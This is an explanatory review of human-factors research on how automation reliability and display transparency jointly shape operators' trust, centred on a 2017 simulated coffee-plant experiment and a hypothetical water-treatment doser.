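# How transparency and reliability together shape operators' trust in automation

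## What reliability, transparency and trust mean in work with automation

Automation is technology that does work people used to do. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions many later studies use, defines it as any technology that selects data, transforms it, makes decisions or controls a process. Automation seldom takes over a job completely. Someone usually still has to monitor the machine, approve what it proposes and step in when it goes wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, call this person the operator. They have studied for decades how much operators trust their machines and whether the machines deserve that trust.

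Operators' trust in a machine ought to depend on how often it is right and how much its display shows. For a long time researchers tended to vary the two together, which made it hard to tell what effect each had. Kaltenbach and Dolgov (2017), in *On the Dual Nature of Transparency and Reliability*, varied them separately and found that poor reliability lowered trust only when the display showed more. Understanding why that result is odd, and what could explain it, requires the field's vocabulary, which is less settled than it looks.

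### An operator and an imperfect machine

In a hypothetical case, an operator works at a plant that turns river water into drinking water. A machine measures how cloudy the incoming water is, calculates the dose of coagulant (a chemical that makes dirt clump together so that filters can catch it) and sets a pump. Every fifteen minutes it proposes a new dose, which the operator can accept or replace with her own.

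A machine's reliability is the share of occasions on which it does or advises the right thing. The figure depends on which occasions are counted. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave students a simulated aid for avoiding collisions between ships. The aid recommended the correct turn on 28 of the 32 trials that called for one, a reliability of 87.5%. That figure leaves out eight other trials in which the aid advised holding course. The students knew that the aid made mistakes but not how many. Most operators are in the same position and have to find out how reliable their machine is.

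Transparency is how much the display shows about what the machine is doing, what it has done, and why. The least transparent display shows the night operator only the proposed dose, while the most transparent also shows her the cloudiness readings, the calculation and a log of the whole shift.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or mechanical, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Dependence is behaviour, such as accepting an automatic doser's dose or leaving the doser to run by itself. Many authors, including Lee and See, call this "reliance". Lee and See distinguish trust from dependence using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but not use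 it because she has no time to switch it on, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. She may also leave a doser she distrusts to run by itself because three alarms are sounding elsewhere in the plant.

Misuse is accepting automation when it is wrong, and disuse is rejecting it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley set out both terms in a 1997 paper, where they used them a little more broadly to mean overreliance and neglect, and they attributed much disuse to false alarms. Lee and See give real examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

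*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) for the US Army Research Laboratory, lists five possible outcomes when a machine makes a proposal to an operator. Two are good: the operator accepts a correct proposal or overrides a wrong one. Two others are misuse and disuse. In the fifth, the operator rightly rejects the proposal but then makes a mistake of her own.

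### What trust rests on

Lee and See group the reasons for trusting a machine into three kinds: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and has done, including how reliable and predictable it is. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that. The night operator might trust the doser because it has been right all week, because she understands the calculation and thinks it is sound, or because she knows its makers designed it for rivers like hers.

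Reliability belongs under performance. Most designers think of transparency as serving process, since an explanation of how the machine arrived at a dose tells the operator about its method. But a log of past doses is also a form of transparency, because it is part of the display, and it shows performance. Operators also use what they know about one to judge the other. An operator who sees enough doses go wrong will start to doubt the method, and one who understands the method can guess where it will fail. A change to the display can therefore alter how much the operator learns about the machine's reliability.

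Calibration is how well an operator's trust matches what the automation can do, as distinct from how high that trust is. Too much trust is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and too little is distrust, which can lead to disuse. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the doser drops from 95% reliability to 65%, but the operator's confidence in it, on a scale from 0 to 100, falls only from 80 to 76. Her resolution is poor, even though confidence of 80 is reasonable on average for a machine that spends half its time at each level. Lee and See add specificity, which has two forms. Functional specificity means trusting parts of the machine differently, such as trusting the cloudiness sensor but doubting the pump. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust as the machine's capability changes over time, such as trusting it less during a spring flood,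 when it performs badly, and more once the river settles.

A questionnaire score of 5 out of 7 cannot be called well or badly calibrated to a reliability of 65%, because no rule sets which score matches that reliability. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable artificial intelligence, points out that calibration is a relation between trust and capability, whereas much research still collects a single overall rating. Ratings at two levels of reliability show whether trust changes when the machine gets worse, which is closer to resolution. Instead of collecting ratings, other researchers count how often people follow the machine. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), studies have used this count to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate dependence, although the two are different ideas.

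### What a display can show

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, explains that "transparency" has two nearly opposite senses in this literature. In the "seeing-through" sense, a transparent machine is one the operator stops noticing. For example, someone steering a distant robot with no perceptible delay feels she is handling the object herself. In the "seeing-into" sense, the machine becomes more visible because its display shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Research on trust mostly uses the second sense, as do the sections that follow.

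The most widely used account of transparency as seeing into a machine is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Situation awareness means perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding them together and projecting what comes next. The model has three levels of information that a display should give to support each of these. Level 1 covers the machine's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. For example, the display might show that the dose is 12 milligrams per litre and that the machine proposes raising it to 15. Level 2 covers the machine's reasoning and the constraints it has taken into account, such as that cloudiness has doubled in an hour and the water is cold. Level 3 covers its projection and the uncertainty attached, such as that the water should clear within forty minutes, with a 70% chance of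 success.

Chen and colleagues did not intend each level of the SAT model to require the ones below it. An operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result (levels 1 and 3). Experimenters have nevertheless usually added the levels cumulatively. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments, eight of which drew on SAT, and all 17 compared less information with more. When operators behave differently with the fuller display in such a comparison, it is often unclear which of the added items caused the change.

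Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, started from robots and divided the matter by topic. Lyons lists four "models" that a robot's operator needs:

- an intentional model, covering what the robot is for and the general principles on which it acts;
- a task model, covering its current goal, its progress, its capabilities in the present conditions and its errors;
- an analytical model, covering how it reaches decisions;
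- an environment model, covering what it registers of terrain, weather, danger and time limits.

A second group of models, which Lyons calls robot-of-human, covers the information the machine has about the person. The experiments on reliability do not use these models.

Neither scheme puts much emphasis on the distinction between current state, past record, reasons and uncertainty, which matters a great deal here. Researchers have used the word "transparency" for all four. Lyons found that some earlier studies used it to mean an explanation of a robot's unexpected behaviour, others used it to mean information about reliability, and one used it to mean telling people why an aid was prone to err. One of the nuclear control-room experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review added displays of the automation's past and ongoing activities. Uncertainty is the most disputed of the four. Chen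 and colleagues put it in level 3, and Pharmer and colleagues list a machine's confidence ratings among the forms of transparency, but *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a 2024 study, treats confidence information as separate from transparency.

Suppose the waterworks' doser got eleven of its last forty doses wrong, and the night operator came on shift after most of those errors. A display of the doser's current state shows her tonight's dose, a display of its reasons shows a plausible calculation, and a display of its uncertainty shows its own estimate of its chances of being right, which may also be wrong. Only the record of past doses shows the eleven errors, and only if someone has marked them as errors. SAT has no separate level for the past record, although Chen and colleagues cite a 2012 proposal by Lee that displays should include the history of a system's performance,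 process and purpose.

### Where in the machine the failure happens

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of an automated system into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In one plant, a machine might only take measurements and leave the rest to people, while in another it might do everything, including operating the pump.

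The stages matter because a machine can fail at one of them while its display describes another. Suppose slime covers the cloudiness sensor, so that it reads the water as clear. The machine then analyses the false reading correctly and selects the dose that follows from it, so a display of its reasoning shows no error. Or suppose the pump jams. The display correctly shows that the machine has selected 15 milligrams per litre, but no coagulant reaches the water. In both cases the machine is more transparent than one that shows only a number, but the operator is no better able to notice the fault.

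A display that covers the stage where the automation fails can help operators find the error. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) built an aid that recommends which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission. Some of its recommendations were wrong because its analysis left out a relevant condition, such as rain on the route. The fuller display charted the analysis, with a symbol for each condition included. When a condition was left out, its symbol was missing, and an operator could find the gap by comparing the chart with the map.

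Kaltenbach and Dolgov manipulated reliability and transparency at different stages of the automation, which solves the old problem of the two factors always changing together. The drawback is that a display can become more detailed without giving the operator any more information about the part that is failing.

### Reading a two-by-two experiment

The simplest way to study reliability and transparency together is to give each factor two levels and test all four combinations. For example, one combination pairs a reliable machine with a sparse display, and another pairs a reliable machine with a full display. Different operators can work under each combination, or the same operators can work under all of them at different times. Some studies use more levels. Lehman (2019), in *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*, crossed two levels of reliability with three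 of transparency.

The reliability effect is trust in the reliable machine minus trust in the unreliable one. A two-by-two experiment yields it twice, once for each display, and the interaction is the difference between the two results:

Interaction = (trust at high reliability − trust at low reliability, with high transparency) − (trust at high reliability − trust at low reliability, with low transparency)

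The scores below are invented, on a trust scale from 0 to 100.

| Effect of transparency | Low transparency: reliable / unreliable | Reliability effect | High transparency: reliable / unreliable | Reliability effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarges the reliability effect | 70 / 66 | 4 | 74 / 48 | 26 | +22 |
| Shrinks it | 72 / 44 | 28 | 70 / 60 | 10 | −18 |
| Leaves it alone | 66 / 46 | 20 | 74 / 54 | 20 | 0 |

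There are good reasons to expect any of the three outcomes. Chen and colleagues warn that trust need not rise with transparency, since a person who learns from the display that a system is unreliable should trust it less. Their argument suggests the pattern in the first row, where the fuller display lowers trust in the unreliable machine by 18 points and leaves trust in the reliable one unchanged.

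The second row fits an argument in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, a 2023 experiment. An operator who can see the reasons for each piece of advice can judge it on its merits, so the machine's poor record should matter less to her. That argument is mainly about accepting and rejecting advice, but it extends fairly naturally to trust. Lee and See give another reason to expect the second row. Drawing on research into trust between people, they report that trust tends to be steady when it has several grounds and volatile when it has only one, so an operator who also understands the machine's process might lose less trust when it makes errors. The third row is what one would expect if the effects of the two factors simply added up, with the fuller display adding eight points whatever the machine's reliability.

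Averages can hide this pattern. In the first row, mean trust across both machines is 68 with the sparse display and 61 with the full one. From those two figures alone, a researcher would conclude that transparency lowers trust by seven points, even though it raised trust in the reliable machine by four. To show that the effect of reliability depends on the display, a researcher has to test the difference between the two effects directly. Finding a statistically significant effect with one display and none with the other is not enough, because two nearly equal effects can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

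Even when an interaction is well established, different patterns in the four scores could have produced it. If the first row were changed so that trust with the sparse display was 50 for the reliable machine and 46 for the unreliable one, and the other two scores stayed the same, the interaction would still be +22. But the fuller display would then have raised trust in the reliable machine by 24 points and in the unreliable one by only 2. The finding to explain would be that operators gave reliable machines credit they had lacked, rather than that they tolerated unreliable ones.

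## The 2017 coffee-production experiment

Operators in Kaltenbach and Dolgov's experiment ran a simulated coffee plant through an interface named the Coffee-O-Matic. This account is based on the abstract of their paper and on descriptions of the experiment in two later master's theses, Lehman's and Short's *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (2026). Lehman gives the most detail. Short's summary of the coffee experiment matches the abstract, but Short's summaries of other people's work need some care. Short reports that *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found an interaction on trust, which it did not.

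### The task and the two factors

The operator had to keep the simulated plant's fluctuating temperature and pressure within a target range by giving the machine commands, which it either carried out or ignored. According to Lehman, reliability in this experiment meant the share of commands the machine carried out. It was 95% at the high level and 65% at the low level.

This kind of unreliability is unusual. In many experiments on trust, including Lehman's own, the machine gives advice, and someone who receives bad advice may not find out until she has acted on it. The Coffee-O-Matic's operator already knew what she wanted done. If the machine didn't carry out a command, the temperature stayed where it was or kept drifting, and she could presumably repeat the command.

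The display had either one line or several. The single line showed the process the machine was running at that moment, and the longer version also showed the processes it had run before. This factor was called transparency, but the extra lines mainly added a record of past processes. They were not meant to explain the machine's reasoning or estimate its chances of success.

Most transparency researchers at the time added different information to their displays than the Coffee-O-Matic experiment did. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies of autonomous systems whose fuller displays gave the system's reasoning, predicted outcomes or uncertainty. The results on trust were inconsistent. In one study, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, while in another, reasoning raised trust and uncertainty did not.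 In Lee and See's terms, displays of reasoning give information about process, whereas the Coffee-O-Matic's extra lines gave information about performance.

Kaltenbach and Dolgov describe manipulating different stages of automation, by which they probably mean that the failures occurred at the stage where the machine carries out an action, while the display changed only the information the operator received. The factors were separate in that adding lines to the display did not make the machine fail more often. But the operator did not experience them separately, because a record of past processes is also evidence of how often the machine carries out commands. That record shows more failures when the machine is 65% reliable than when it is 95% reliable, so some interaction between the factors is close to what one would predict from the set-up alone.

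Transparency and reliability should interact more or less strongly depending on how a failure appears in the record. A line stating that the machine had not carried out a command would be hard to misread. If the record listed only the processes that ran, an ignored command would leave no entry, and the operator would have to remember giving it to notice the failure.

### Results on each trust scale

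The operators rated their trust on two questionnaires. One was the Trust in Automated Systems Scale, which has twelve statements, five of them expressing distrust. Researchers commonly combine the twelve ratings into one score. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a study of decisions about hazardous weather in aviation, used a similar twelve-item scale, reversing the five distrust ratings and averaging all twelve. Kaltenbach and Dolgov also analyzed the positively worded statements separately and found the interaction there.

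Lehman reports that, on those statements, the fuller display lowered trust in the unreliable machine but made no difference to trust in the reliable one. According to the abstract, poor reliability did not lower trust when the display was sparse. Together, these results imply that operators gave lower ratings to the unreliable machine when its history was visible, and roughly the same ratings in the other three combinations.

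The odd result is therefore that, with the sparse display, operators trusted a machine that failed to respond to about one command in three roughly as much as one that failed to respond to one in twenty. Much other research suggests trust should have clearly dropped. Lehman cites a 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, which pooled experiments on trust in robots and found that performance factors, including reliability, shifted trust by about 0.71 of a standard deviation, a sizeable effect for psychology. "Not negatively affected" is also a stronger phrase than a non-significant difference can support, since a small drop in trust may have gone undetected. A drop that small would still be surprising, given how much the machines differed in reliability.

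On the full Trust in Automated Systems Scale, Lehman reports a significant effect of transparency but none of reliability. This doesn't quite fit the pattern on the positive statements. In an invented example of that pattern, trust is 70 in three of the combinations and 50 for the unreliable machine with the fuller display. The reliable machine then averages 70 across the two displays and the unreliable one 60, while the sparse display averages 70 across the two machines and the fuller one 60. Both overall effects are ten points, so one would expect to find both or neither. The distrust statements may have followed another pattern, or two similar effects may have fallen on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

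Neither factor affected scores on the second questionnaire, the Human-Computer Trust Scale. This is presumably the scale that Madsen and Gregor published in 2000, which Lehman adapted for a later experiment and reprints in full. It has 25 statements, five on each of five topics: the system's reliability, its technical competence, how understandable it is, the user's faith in it and the user's personal attachment to it. Many of the statements concern advice, such as whether the user believes the system's advice without knowing for certain that it is correct. Operators may have found some of these hard to answer because the Coffee-O-Matic was designed to carry out commands. Other statements are about whether the user would feel a sense of loss if the system were unavailable, which seems unlikely for someone who has just started using a simulated coffee machine.

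Still, five of the statements are about reliability, including "The system performs reliably," on which a machine that ignored a third of its commands should have scored badly. The mean of 25 ratings could easily hide a drop in five of them, so the lack of an overall effect does not prove that operators thought the two machines equally reliable. But without an overall effect, the main finding depends on the choice of scale, as Lehman points out, and on the choice of items within it, which raises the risk that the interaction is a chance result.

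Lehman used the experiment to plan the sample for a new one and cites effects of at least 0.06 in partial eta squared. Partial eta squared is the proportion of the variation in scores that an effect explains, after setting aside the variation explained by the other effects. By the usual convention, 0.06 is a medium effect.

### Two explanations for the tolerance of failure

Kaltenbach and Dolgov give two reasons why low reliability did not hurt trust when the display was sparse: operators could make up for a failure with almost no effort (the "trivial cost of corrective behaviors"), and they did not understand the system's history. These reasons describe operators in quite different states of knowledge, although the abstract joins them with "and" as if they were parts of one explanation.

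When a failure is easy to correct, the operator gives a command, sees that nothing has happened, and gives it again. She may know that this happens about a third of the time, but she doesn't mind, because even at 65% reliability a few attempts will nearly always get the command through. Her trust is then a reasonable response to how little the failures inconvenience her. There may not even be much trust involved, because Lee and See's definition requires a person to have something to lose.

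An operator with a poor grasp of the machine's history is mistaken about the machine. The single line shows her only the current process, the next process replaces it, and nothing on the screen totals the failures. When she fills in the questionnaire, she has only a general impression that the machine mostly worked. Because the display masked the failures, she trusts the machine more than she would if she knew its record.

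Masking is possible even when the operator gives every command herself. At 65% reliability about one command in three fails, so she very likely noticed some failures, but she could have done so and still had little idea of how many there had been. She may also have misjudged the cause of some failures. Temperature and pressure fluctuated anyway, so when a reading failed to improve after a command, she might have blamed the coffee process instead of the machine.

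The ease of correcting failures cannot explain the interaction by itself. Repeating a command was presumably just as easy with several lines on the display as with one. If operators forgave failures only because they were easy to fix, they should have forgiven them with the fuller display too, but they did not. Perhaps a visible list of failures leads an operator to judge the machine by how often it carries out commands rather than by how much trouble it causes her. That is plausible, but it gives the record an important role again. Masking explains the difference between the displays more directly, since only the longer one showed a history.

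The two reasons could also work together. A failure that takes a second to fix is easy to forget, so quick correction might be part of why operators lost track of the history. This may be the intended explanation.

The choice of display depends largely on which reason matters more. If operators know about the failures and do not mind, the sparse display does little harm, and a fuller one might discourage them from using a machine that works well enough for them. If they do not know, the sparse display leaves them unaware of a fault that would become serious if the same machine and display were used for a job where an ignored command spoiled a batch or hurt someone.

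### Why the design cannot separate them

The experiment varied only reliability and the display. Correcting the machine was easy in all four combinations, so there was no harder condition for comparison. The questionnaires covered operators' attitudes to the machine but not how many commands it had ignored. High trust in an unreliable machine with a sparse display is therefore equally consistent with operators dismissing the failures and with their losing count of them. The abstract's statement that trust held up "due to" these two causes is an interpretation that the experiment did not test.

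Some changes to the experiment would help to tell the two apart. Each row below assumes the unreliable machine and the one-line display.

| Change | If operators know of the failures and do not mind | If operators do not know how many there were |
|---|---|---|
| Ask operators what share of commands failed | They answer close to 35% | They answer well below 35% |
| Make each correction slow or expensive | Trust falls | Trust changes little, unless costly failures are also easier to remember |
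| Tell operators the failure rate | Trust changes little | Trust falls |

The second row shows why varying the amount of work lost to a failure might not answer the question. Losing a minute's work is both more annoying and more memorable than losing a second's. An experimenter who increased the loss would need to check what operators remembered as well as how much they trusted the machine.

The design allows clutter to be set aside as a rival explanation. Operators might have disliked the fuller display because it had more text, but that should have lowered their trust in the reliable machine as well, and on the positive statements it did not. It remains uncertain which part of the longer display affected trust. Operators may have responded to the failures themselves or to a more general sense of how the machine behaved over time.

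The result may also not apply to displays that explain a machine's reasoning. Based on the coffee experiment, Lehman hypothesized that greater transparency would lower trust in an unreliable aid. But the transparency in Lehman's experiment was the analysis behind the aid's current recommendation, with no record of its earlier ones. If the record is what lowered trust in the Coffee-O-Matic, there is no strong reason to expect an explanation to do the same.

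Short later asked the question in the table's first row in a very different task. Students used automated snowfall forecasts to decide whether to close a school, and at the end they estimated how often the forecasts had been wrong. In the first of two experiments, students whose forecasts were 70% reliable estimated an error rate of 32% on average, close to the true 30%. Those whose forecasts were 90% reliable estimated 16%, when the true rate was 10%. The second experiment gave similar averages of 32% and 18%. Short excluded answers above 80% from these averages because some students seemed to have misunderstood the question.

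People can evidently estimate a failure rate fairly well without a running record, and where Short's students erred, they remembered too many failures. This counts somewhat against the idea that operators with a sparse display are bound to underestimate how often a machine fails. But the students had only twenty forecasts to remember, and after every decision they saw how much snow had fallen and read whether the forecast had pointed to the right choice. A Coffee-O-Matic operator had to work out from the temperature and pressure whether the machine had carried out her command. Each student also gave a single estimate for all the forecasts, rather than separate ones for those with and without the extra weather data, so the figures cannot show whether a fuller display changes what people remember.

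## How a display without history hides failures

Unlike Short's students, many operators are not told after each decision whether the machine was right. Kaltenbach and Dolgov's second explanation is that operators did not understand the system's history. This assumes that a machine can fail repeatedly in front of an operator without much changing her opinion of it.

### From a failure to lower trust

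Suppose the doser at the waterworks proposes 12 milligrams per litre when the river water needs 18. The failure will lower the night operator's trust only if it leaves a sign she can see, she notices the sign, and she blames the doser. She must also remember the failure, along with the doser's other failures, when she next judges how good the doser is.

On a display that shows only the current dose, the failure may leave no sign, because 12 looks like any other number. Sarter and Woods, who studied pilots working with cockpit automation, wrote about this kind of problem in 1994. Kaber, in *Utility of Automation Function Transparency and Usability in Supervisory Control*, cites them on "strong and silent" automation, which acts without giving feedback, so operators lose track of its mode. The day-long drift of the *Royal Majesty* is a well-known case from the field. Such cases show that trained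 people can miss what a machine is doing for a long time, but not how much they would have trusted it had they known.

Operators can also miss a sign that is on the screen. Kaber had 48 people supervise a simulated drone using one of three displays. The poorest showed the drone's system readings as bare numbers, and operators had to look up the normal ranges in a document. The middle one printed the normal range beside each reading, and the best one added an icon when a reading went out of range. Operators detected 81.0% of the warnings with the poorest display, 91.7% with the middle one and 95.1% with the best. The icon did not significantly raise the detection rate over the middle display, but it cut the average detection time from 9.8 seconds to 4.1. The displays differed in other ways too, and the faults were in the drone's systems rather than in automated advice. Still, the figures give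 some idea of how often people miss visible signs when they have to work out for themselves that a number is abnormal.

When the night operator notices cloudy water leaving the filters, she has to decide what caused it. It might be the doser, rain upstream, or a pump setting she changed an hour ago. A display of the current dose helps her little. A record of past shifts might help more, if it shows that the water turned cloudy after every low dose, including those on dry nights.

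A record of failures should help most with memory, because without one the operator has to count them herself while doing the rest of her job.

### A simple model of masking

Let q be the fraction of failures that the operator notices, blames on the machine and remembers. If she counts every other occasion as a success, a machine whose true reliability is r will seem to have a reliability of:

Perceived reliability = 1 − q(1 − r)

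The model is only an illustration, and the values of q below are invented.

| Fraction of failures registered (q) | 65% machine looks like | 95% machine looks like | Perceived gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 65% | 95% | 30 points |
| 0.8 | 72% | 96% | 24 points |
| 0.6 | 79% | 97% | 18 points |
| 0.4 | 86% | 98% | 12 points |
| 0.2 | 93% | 99% | 6 points |

The perceived gap is always q times the true gap. Even a reasonably careful operator can have a q as low as 0.4. If she notices 80% of failures, blames the machine for 70% of those, and remembers 70% of the ones she blames on it, q is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.39. An alarm that made her notice every failure would raise q only to 0.49. A record that spared her from relying on memory would raise it to 0.56, and one that also identified the cause of each failure would raise it to 0.8.

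If a history display doubles q from 0.4 to 0.8, the operator's estimate of the 95% machine's reliability falls from 98% to 96%, while the estimate for the 65% machine falls from 86% to 72%. The second drop is seven times as large because the 65% machine fails seven times as often. If trust follows perceived reliability, this is close to the pattern in the coffee experiment, where the fuller display reduced trust only in the unreliable machine.

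The model fits the results for the sparse display less well. A gap of 12 points should still produce some difference in trust, although a questionnaire might not detect it. The gap would fall below five points only if operators lost track of about five failures in six, which seems a lot for people who had given every failed command themselves.

Masking requires failures to disappear more often than successes, as they would from a log that listed only completed actions. An operator who forgot both at the same rate would have less evidence about the machine, but the evidence would not be biased.

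The value of q is also unlikely to be the same for a good machine and a bad one. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, put 30 people in a driving simulator with an automated system that was right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time. Participants rated their own awareness of the situation at 2.74 out of 5 with the 100% system, 3.05 with the 75% system and 3.26 with the 50% system. One participant in the first group said she had virtually stopped watching the road by the last few trials. If people watch a bad machine more closely, they will catch a larger share of its failures. With q at 0.6 for the 65% machine and 0.2 for the 95% machine, the two would look 79% and 99% reliable, a gap of 20 points. Masking should therefore be weakest for the machines that fail most, unless something else keeps the operator from looking.

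### Judging reliability from experience

People misjudge an automated system's reliability even when they see whether it was right each time. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses three experiments in which 260 students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each ship, the students saw the correct answer, their own answer and the adviser's, then used a slider to estimate how likely the adviser was to be right next time. On average, their estimates moved towards the adviser's true reliability but lagged behind it and did not fully reach it. The most recent outcome had a large effect on the estimates.

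Strickland and colleagues compared several mathematical accounts of this learning. One of the simplest is the delta rule:

New estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 when the adviser is right and 0 when it is wrong, and α is the learning rate. A failure that the operator misses counts as a 1. The average outcome she learns from is therefore 1 − q(1 − r), and her estimate eventually fluctuates around this value, as in the masking model.

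She may not get that far in a short session. A version of the rule with a slow and a fast learning process described the students best overall, and its slow rate averaged between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on the condition. At a rate of 0.03, the slow process alone needs about 23 outcomes to close half the distance between expected and actual reliability. An operator who began by expecting 80% and noticed every failure would then estimate the 65% machine's reliability at about 73% and the 95% machine's at about 88%. Her estimates would differ by 15 points instead of 30, about the same difference the model predicts if she registers half the failures. Flat trust ratings after a brief experiment could therefore come from slow learning as easily as from a display that hides failures.

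Some students barely seemed to learn. Among those whose data clearly favoured one account, the share best described by no learning ranged from 7% to 47% across conditions. The share was highest in a condition where the researchers told students that the adviser had been 90% reliable in the past, and the adviser's reliability then fell to 70% for forty ships before recovering.

Level trust is weak evidence that a display is hiding failures, because trust can stay level even when people see every outcome. In an experiment reported in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), 80 people recruited online judged whether images contained more orange or more blue, with advice from an automated assistant. After each of 300 images, they learned the right answer and whether they had chosen it. For half of them, the assistant's reliability rose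 from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points, and for the others it fell from 100% to 50%. Participants rated their trust every ten images, and it did not follow reliability in either group, although those who began with the reliable assistant trusted it more throughout. Their accuracy did rise and fall with the assistant's, so they were evidently taking its advice. Holland and Neyedli did not ask how reliable the assistant seemed, so we can't tell whether participants missed the changes or noticed them without changing their trust.

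*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports that feedback on trust calibration did not help people use automated advice more accurately, nor did it add to the benefits of transparency.

### Telling operators the figure

The evidence is mixed on whether telling operators a machine's true reliability lowers their trust, and whether it does so most when the machine is unreliable. Both should happen if operators overrate the machine because they have lost track of its failures.

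Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had people tell friend from foe among simulated soldiers using an identification aid. Such aids send a laser query from a rifle to a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. A reply always meant the target was a friend, but no reply meant only "unknown", since the target might be an enemy, a civilian or a friend without a working transponder. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) reports that half of the participants learned how likely the "unknown" reading was to be correct.

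*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of the Canadian defence project behind this work, reports that participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability, and that telling them the true figure led to appropriate trust and dependence. The researchers could check whether dependence was appropriate by calculating how ready to shoot a participant should be, given the proportion of enemies and the payoffs for right and wrong decisions, and comparing that with how ready she was. The findings support the idea that people need help to know how good a machine is. They are weaker support for masking, which requires people to err in one direction, because people who have difficulty estimating reliability may guess too low as often as too high.

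In some experiments, disclosure made people think better of the machine. Du and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Dzindolet and others, in which participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in 200 slides with the help of an aid. The half who were told afterwards how many errors the aid had made in total rated it more favourably than the others did. This error total, a simple display of history, had the opposite effect to the coffee machine's record, which lowered trust in the unreliable machine.

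Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) found something similar in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of 70 people who searched sonar images for mines. Participants used an aid that was right on 83% of the images, and during the main trials they got no feedback on whether they or the aid had been right. Those who knew the aid's false-alarm rate trusted it more than those who did not.

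One possible reason is that operators also blame machines for errors the machines did not make. After some practice, Knocton and colleagues' participants were right about 84% of the time without the aid. Suppose one of them takes her own judgement as the truth, and her errors are unrelated to the aid's. She will catch 84% of the aid's real errors, but she will also count it as wrong on the 16% of its correct answers where she is mistaken. The aid will then seem to be wrong on about 28% of images, when the true figure is 17%. The masking model needs another term to cover this:

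Perceived reliability = 1 − q(1 − r) − fr

If the operator notices 40% of failures (q = 0.4) and mistakes 10% of correct outputs for failures (f = 0.1), the 95% reliable machine looks about 89% reliable to her and the 65% reliable machine about 80%. Because she underrates the first and overrates the second, learning their true reliability should raise her trust in the first and lower it in the second. That would explain why a history display lowers trust in an unreliable machine while a disclosed reliability figure raises trust in a fairly reliable one, though none of these experiments tested this explanation.

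In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers studied how experience changes people's views of automation after they are given false reliability figures. The automation was 75% reliable, but the researchers told some participants 90%, others 60%, and a third group the truth. One experiment lasted two days and another four. At the start, participants expected the reliability they had been told. After the first day, the reliability perceived by those told 90% no longer differed detectably from the true figure, but those told 60% kept underrating the automation to the end.

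If masking had caused people to miss failures, they should have kept an estimate that was too high and gradually given up one that was too low. The opposite happened, at least in this task. People noticed enough failures to lower an inflated opinion within a day or so, and they seem to have discounted the successes. The false figures made little difference to how much they used the automation.

The wording used to describe a system's reliability seems to affect trust less than the reliability itself. At the start of each drive, Li and colleagues described the system's reliability in terms of either success or failure. For the 75% system, for example, the text gave either a relatively high chance of success or a relatively low chance of failure. Trust averaged 3.47 out of 5 with the positive wording and 3.56 with the negative, which was not a statistically significant difference. Reliability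 made a much larger difference: trust averaged 4.05, 3.40 and 3.09 for the systems that were right 100%, 75% and 50% of the time. The comparison between levels is rough because there were only ten people at each. It also can't separate the effect of using the system from the effect of being told about it, because both wordings told participants roughly how reliable the system was.

### Visible outcomes and unread logs

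Li and colleagues' participants could often see when the system was wrong. As the car approached a junction in fog, the system either reported an obstacle and suggested braking or reported a clear road and suggested driving on. Participants had seven seconds to choose, with the junction in view. When half of the suggestions were wrong, participants followed 52% of all suggestions and still made the right choice about 95% of the time. They must have recognised nearly all the wrong suggestions, even though the display gave them the false information and kept no record of earlier suggestions.

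A sparse display therefore hides failures only when the operator has no other good way to detect them. The night operator would hardly need a log if badly treated water turned cloudy in a glass tank beside her within a minute. But she would go on thinking well of the doser if the water clogged the filters six hours later, when the day shift would find the problem. The coffee machine's operators were between these two cases, because they had to infer failures from the temperature and pressure.

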